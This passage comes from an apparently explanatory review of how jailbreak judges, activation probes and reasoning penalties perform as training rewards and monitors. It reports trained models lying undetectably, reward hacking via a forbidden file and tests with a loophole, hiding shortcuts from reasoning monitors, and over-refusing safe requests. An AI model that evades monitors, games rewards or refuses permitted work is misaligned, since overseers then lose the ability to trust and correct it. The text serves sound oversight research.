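Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, and the judges' accuracy was close to chance. This result does not describe attack outputs in general, because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals. The remaining cases still matter a lot for training, because an attacker learns from the responses that a judge accepts.

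The judges also shared errors, as those in Zhou's experiments did. Three of the four judges' accuracy fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on responses that all the other judges got wrong.

### The effect of repeated attempts

Best-of-N gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts a fraction f of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one of n harmless responses is

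1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false-accept rate of 2% and 100 responses, the probability of at least one false accept is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.87. Attacks on a target that never wrote anything harmful would therefore have a reported success rate of about 87%.

| Harmless responses per request | False-accept rate of 0.1% | False-accept rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 40% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 87% |
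| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The judge could wrongly accept no more than about one in 2,000 harmless responses if the chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is to stay below 5%.

When the judge's errors cluster on certain requests, repeated attempts produce a false success on fewer requests. If a judge wrongly accepts 20% of harmless responses to a tenth of the requests and none to the others, its average rate is still 2%, but after 100 attempts only about 10% of requests have a false success. A trained attacker may produce more false successes than either calculation suggests, because it can learn to elicit the responses that the judge wrongly accepts.

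Li and colleagues counted a false statement as successfully elicited if any of 25 prompts worked. Their investigator succeeded on 81.7% of the statements before any training on the reward and on 85.2% after full training. Repeated attempts evidently account for much of that success, but we can't tell how much of it is real without the judge's false-accept rate.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. With a precision of 0.22 and independent errors, the chance that at least one of ten flagged responses is truly harmful is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or 0.92. But if the target always refuses a request, all ten are false accepts. A person can usually tell these cases apart by reading a few of the responses.

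### Judges that miss harmful responses

Correcting for precision removes false accepts from the success rate but does not count the harmful responses that the judge misses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured both kinds of error on 596 responses, each labelled by three people. One judge was a classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark, trained to detect harmful responses, and the others were general-purpose models prompted to judge.

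Recall is the share of harmful responses that a judge flags. The last two columns of the table follow from Gao's figures, which imply that about 45% of the responses were truly harmful.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate | Corrected for precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 8% |
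| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 3% |

The measured success rate for the same responses ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Multiplying each judge's rate by its precision brings the classifier's figure close to the true rate but makes the other three estimates slightly worse. A full correction also divides by recall, which requires people to label some of the responses the judge did not flag. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only flagged responses, so recall can't be estimated from their data.

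The comparison favored the classifier because HarmBench's developers built the dataset to validate that classifier. The general-purpose judges were small models, and Gao didn't tune their prompts or test any frontier models, so stronger judges may not have such low recall.

Precision measured on one set of responses may not apply to another. The HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's test, but in the sample that Schwinn and colleagues used, it was 45% accurate on one target's responses to unmodified harmful requests and 58% accurate on another's. Precision also falls when harmful responses are rarer, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Based on Gao's figures, the classifier wrongly labels about 16% of harmless responses as harmful. If only 5% of responses were harmful, its precision would drop from 0.835 to about 0.24. Precision therefore needs to be measured on a separate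 labelled sample for each combination of attack method and target.

The best judge for measuring attacks may not be the best one for training an attacker. Qwen2.5-7B missed 83% of harmful responses, so it badly underestimates the success rate. But it wrongly labeled only about 1% of harmless responses as harmful, compared with 16% for the classifier. As a reward, it might mislead an attacker less, as long as it labeled enough responses as harmful for the attacker to learn.

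## Rewards read from a model's activations or written reasoning

A trainer can also take a reward from a model's internal activations or from the reasoning it writes before its answer. Developers already monitor both for misbehaviour, so using them as rewards adds the risk that training will make them less useful for auditing.

### How a probe's score becomes a reward

A probe, as in the search for truth using consistency, is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Here it learns from labelled examples to read a property such as "this claim is unsupported". The simplest kind computes

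score = w · z + b

where z is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training sets w and b, but the probe can detect only distinctions that the activations contain.

A probe's score can serve as a reward or, for an unwanted property, as a penalty. Its effect depends on which model's activations the probe reads. If they come from a frozen copy of the starting model that processes the policy's text, the same text always gets the same score. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) points out that the policy then can't raise its reward by changing its own activations. It has to write different text, which the probe may wrongly accept.

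If the probe reads the policy's own activations, the score of the same text can change during training, as it can with a live judge. The most direct cause is computing gradients through the probe, because the trainer then adjusts the weights to improve the score of text already written. Even if the trainer treats the score as a fixed number, as GRPO does, the activations may shift as a side effect.

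### Fewer hallucinations at a lower cost

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reduce false factual claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained the probes to predict whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, would label a claim in Gemma's answers as supported or hallucinated.

When a probe flags a claim, the policy chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, estimate whether a retraction or correction resolves the problem. During training, they run on a frozen copy of the starting model. The reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic, both given by the starting model acting as a judge.

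The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 points came from the policy making fewer false claims in the first place. The other 48 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the policy wrote it. Of these, 35 came from the rest of the answer becoming more careful and 13 from the corrections themselves. The untrained model, with the same monitor and inserted corrections, already reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, so training probably accounts for less than half of the total reduction.

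The probes' main advantage was cost. Computing their rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. The probes also chose better corrections than Gemma did when it was asked to grade them in words. With 256 candidate corrections per hallucination, the probes' success rate was nearly 15 points higher.

Prasad and colleagues checked for several kinds of exploitation. The policy made 63.4 claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not reduce errors by making fewer claims. Gemini chose the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons, so training doesn't seem to have lowered their overall quality. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained policy's activations as on the frozen copy's, though this check used a single training run.

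Even with these checks, a systematic mistake by Gemini could count as an improvement, because Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, with the same prompts and tools. The researchers audited some labels by hand to reduce this risk. They also acknowledge that more optimization might eventually lead the policy to exploit the probes.

### Training with a lie detector

An experiment that deliberately rewarded undetected lies shows more clearly when a policy exploits a probe. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built 65,000 examples, each pairing a truthful response with one that contradicted information in the prompt. They trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest.

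The setup imitates cheap human labellers who like a convincing lie but reject one that the detector flags. An undetected lie is worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The chance that a labeller prefers a lie to the truth is

exp(value of the lie) / (exp(value of the lie) + exp(value of the truth))

This gives a 73% chance that labellers prefer an undetected lie to the truth, and a 12% chance for a detected one. (The paper gives 5% for detected lies, which doesn't follow from its formula.) If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, labellers prefer the lie in 0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t of all comparisons. With t = 0.57, that is 38%, so on average they prefer the truth.

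Yet a policy trained with GRPO against this detector lied in 93% of its responses. It must have learned to produce the kinds of lies the detector missed. This happened even though the detector read activations from the original model, which stayed frozen throughout.

| Training method | Lies the detector catches | Responses that are lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
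| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Cundy and Gleave identify three conditions that favour honesty:

- **A sensitive detector.** With GRPO, the share of lies rose sharply, to more than 85%, once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of them.
- **Little exploration.** DPO learns from existing pairs of responses instead of trying out new ones. Its policies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.
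- **A strong drift penalty.** With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of responses. A strong one brought lying close to zero by keeping the policy near an honest reference model.

The drift penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 91% of lies. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers could use such a strong penalty on frontier models, because reasoning training increasingly uses weak ones. The experiment also used a single dataset and models that had already learned to be honest.

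### What the 2026 experiments add

Later work confirms that evasion depends on the setup, and distinguishes changing a policy's behaviour from keeping the probe accurate. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, a model could either solve a number puzzle or open a forbidden file containing the answer. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

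Fel and colleagues then changed each response's reward r to

r − λ · s

where s is the number of standard deviations by which its probe score exceeds its group's average, and λ is at most 0.4. This nearly eliminated use of the file, and honest solutions rose to 96–98%. A penalty based on a random direction in the activations didn't help, so the probe must have supplied useful information.

The original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on permitted actions and its accuracy on forbidden ones) started at 0.98. It fell to 0.57, close to chance, when gradients passed through the score, but only to 0.87–0.90 when they didn't. A newly trained probe reached at least 0.97 in every case, so the activations still contained the information needed to tell permitted actions from forbidden ones.

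Their second experiment, on harmful requests, shows that the most effective method for reducing the behaviour can have drawbacks. The table gives results for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the chance that the original probe scores a random harmful answer above a random safe one.

| Training signal | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Original probe |
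|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Policy's activations, with gradients through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Policy's activations, score used as a reward | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Frozen copy's activations, score used as a reward | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

The last two methods preserved the probe but made the model refuse a fifth of safe requests. In longer runs with the frozen copy, the answers became moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were useless. These results come from one run per setting.

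*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) finds that frozen probes fail and continuously updated ones work. This is compatible with the point above because only the probe's weights were frozen. The activations still came from the policy, with gradients passing through the probe's score. With a fixed probe, the measured penalty fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40. Updating the probe after every training step reduced harmfulness much further.

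The same method raised a reasoning model's honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63 with one probe, and to 0.75 with several. The model's answers stayed coherent. However, a probe can penalize a bad answer without specifying a good one, and in the harmfulness experiments many responses were disrupted text.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report the least encouraging results, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole in the tests and penalized responses flagged by a probe or a judge model, but most runs still ended in reward hacking.

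For comparison, they simulated monitors by flipping correct labels at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that were at least as accurate before training. This matches the worked example of a faulty verifier, in which random errors slow learning but the policy can learn to exploit systematic ones.

Wong and colleagues also found that the policy's activations shifted away from what the probe detected, even without gradients through the score. Fel and colleagues saw a smaller loss of accuracy in the same situation, possibly because opening a forbidden file is a single, distinct action, which is probably easier to detect than a flawed program. Probes trained on examples from the programming task itself did suppress reward hacking, but the activations still shifted on new training runs.

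### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A model's written reasoning is easier to monitor than its activations, because people can read it. It is useful evidence of a shortcut only if the model tends to mention the shortcuts it takes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

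Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by the frequency of related terms. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

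Before the penalty, nothing in the reward discouraged the model from mentioning a shortcut, so it fairly reliably mentioned the ones it took. With the penalty, a response could score better either by avoiding the shortcut or by not mentioning it. The reward couldn't distinguish these cases, so the lack of a mention became weaker evidence that the model hadn't taken a shortcut.

Suppose 20% of responses took shortcuts before training and 25.2% did afterwards, a rise of 26%, and that honest responses never mention one. Among responses that mention no shortcut, the share that took one anyway would be

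- before: 0.20 × 0.112 / (0.20 × 0.112 + 0.80) = 2.7%
- after: 0.252 × 0.364 / (0.252 × 0.364 + 0.748) = 10.9%.

A response with no mention of a shortcut would therefore be four times as likely to rely on one. The reasoning kept some value because it still mentioned nearly two thirds of the model's shortcuts.

The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. In a comparable run without the accidental pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

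Training doesn't always weaken a signal in this way. *Drop the Act* (2026) used a probe to discourage reasoning that a model writes for show after it has settled on an answer. After training, the frozen probe still perfectly separated this kind of reasoning from genuine reasoning, as labelled by a separate test. This is good evidence that the behaviour really changed, at least for the one model and benchmark tested.

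### The case for and against

The best argument for using probes as rewards is that they can make feedback practical where checking each answer takes too many resources. They can also target properties that are represented in a model's activations but not reliably reflected in its output. Fel and colleagues add that ordinary training already threatens monitoring, because rewarding only the final result does nothing to keep a model's reasoning legible. Avoiding rewards based on a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee that monitoring will keep working.

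The main argument against these rewards is that a monitor may stop working without the developer noticing. A newly trained probe can often recover the property, but the developer has to know that the old probe has failed and have suitable labelled examples. Fel and colleagues tested their probes on text written before the new training, so the probes might do worse on the trained policy's own responses. They leave open whether their results hold for frontier models and longer runs.

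The case against penalizing written reasoning is stronger than the case against penalizing activations. A new probe may find information that the old one misses, but rereading the reasoning can't reveal a shortcut it never mentions. Google could measure these unmentioned shortcuts only because it also examined the solutions.
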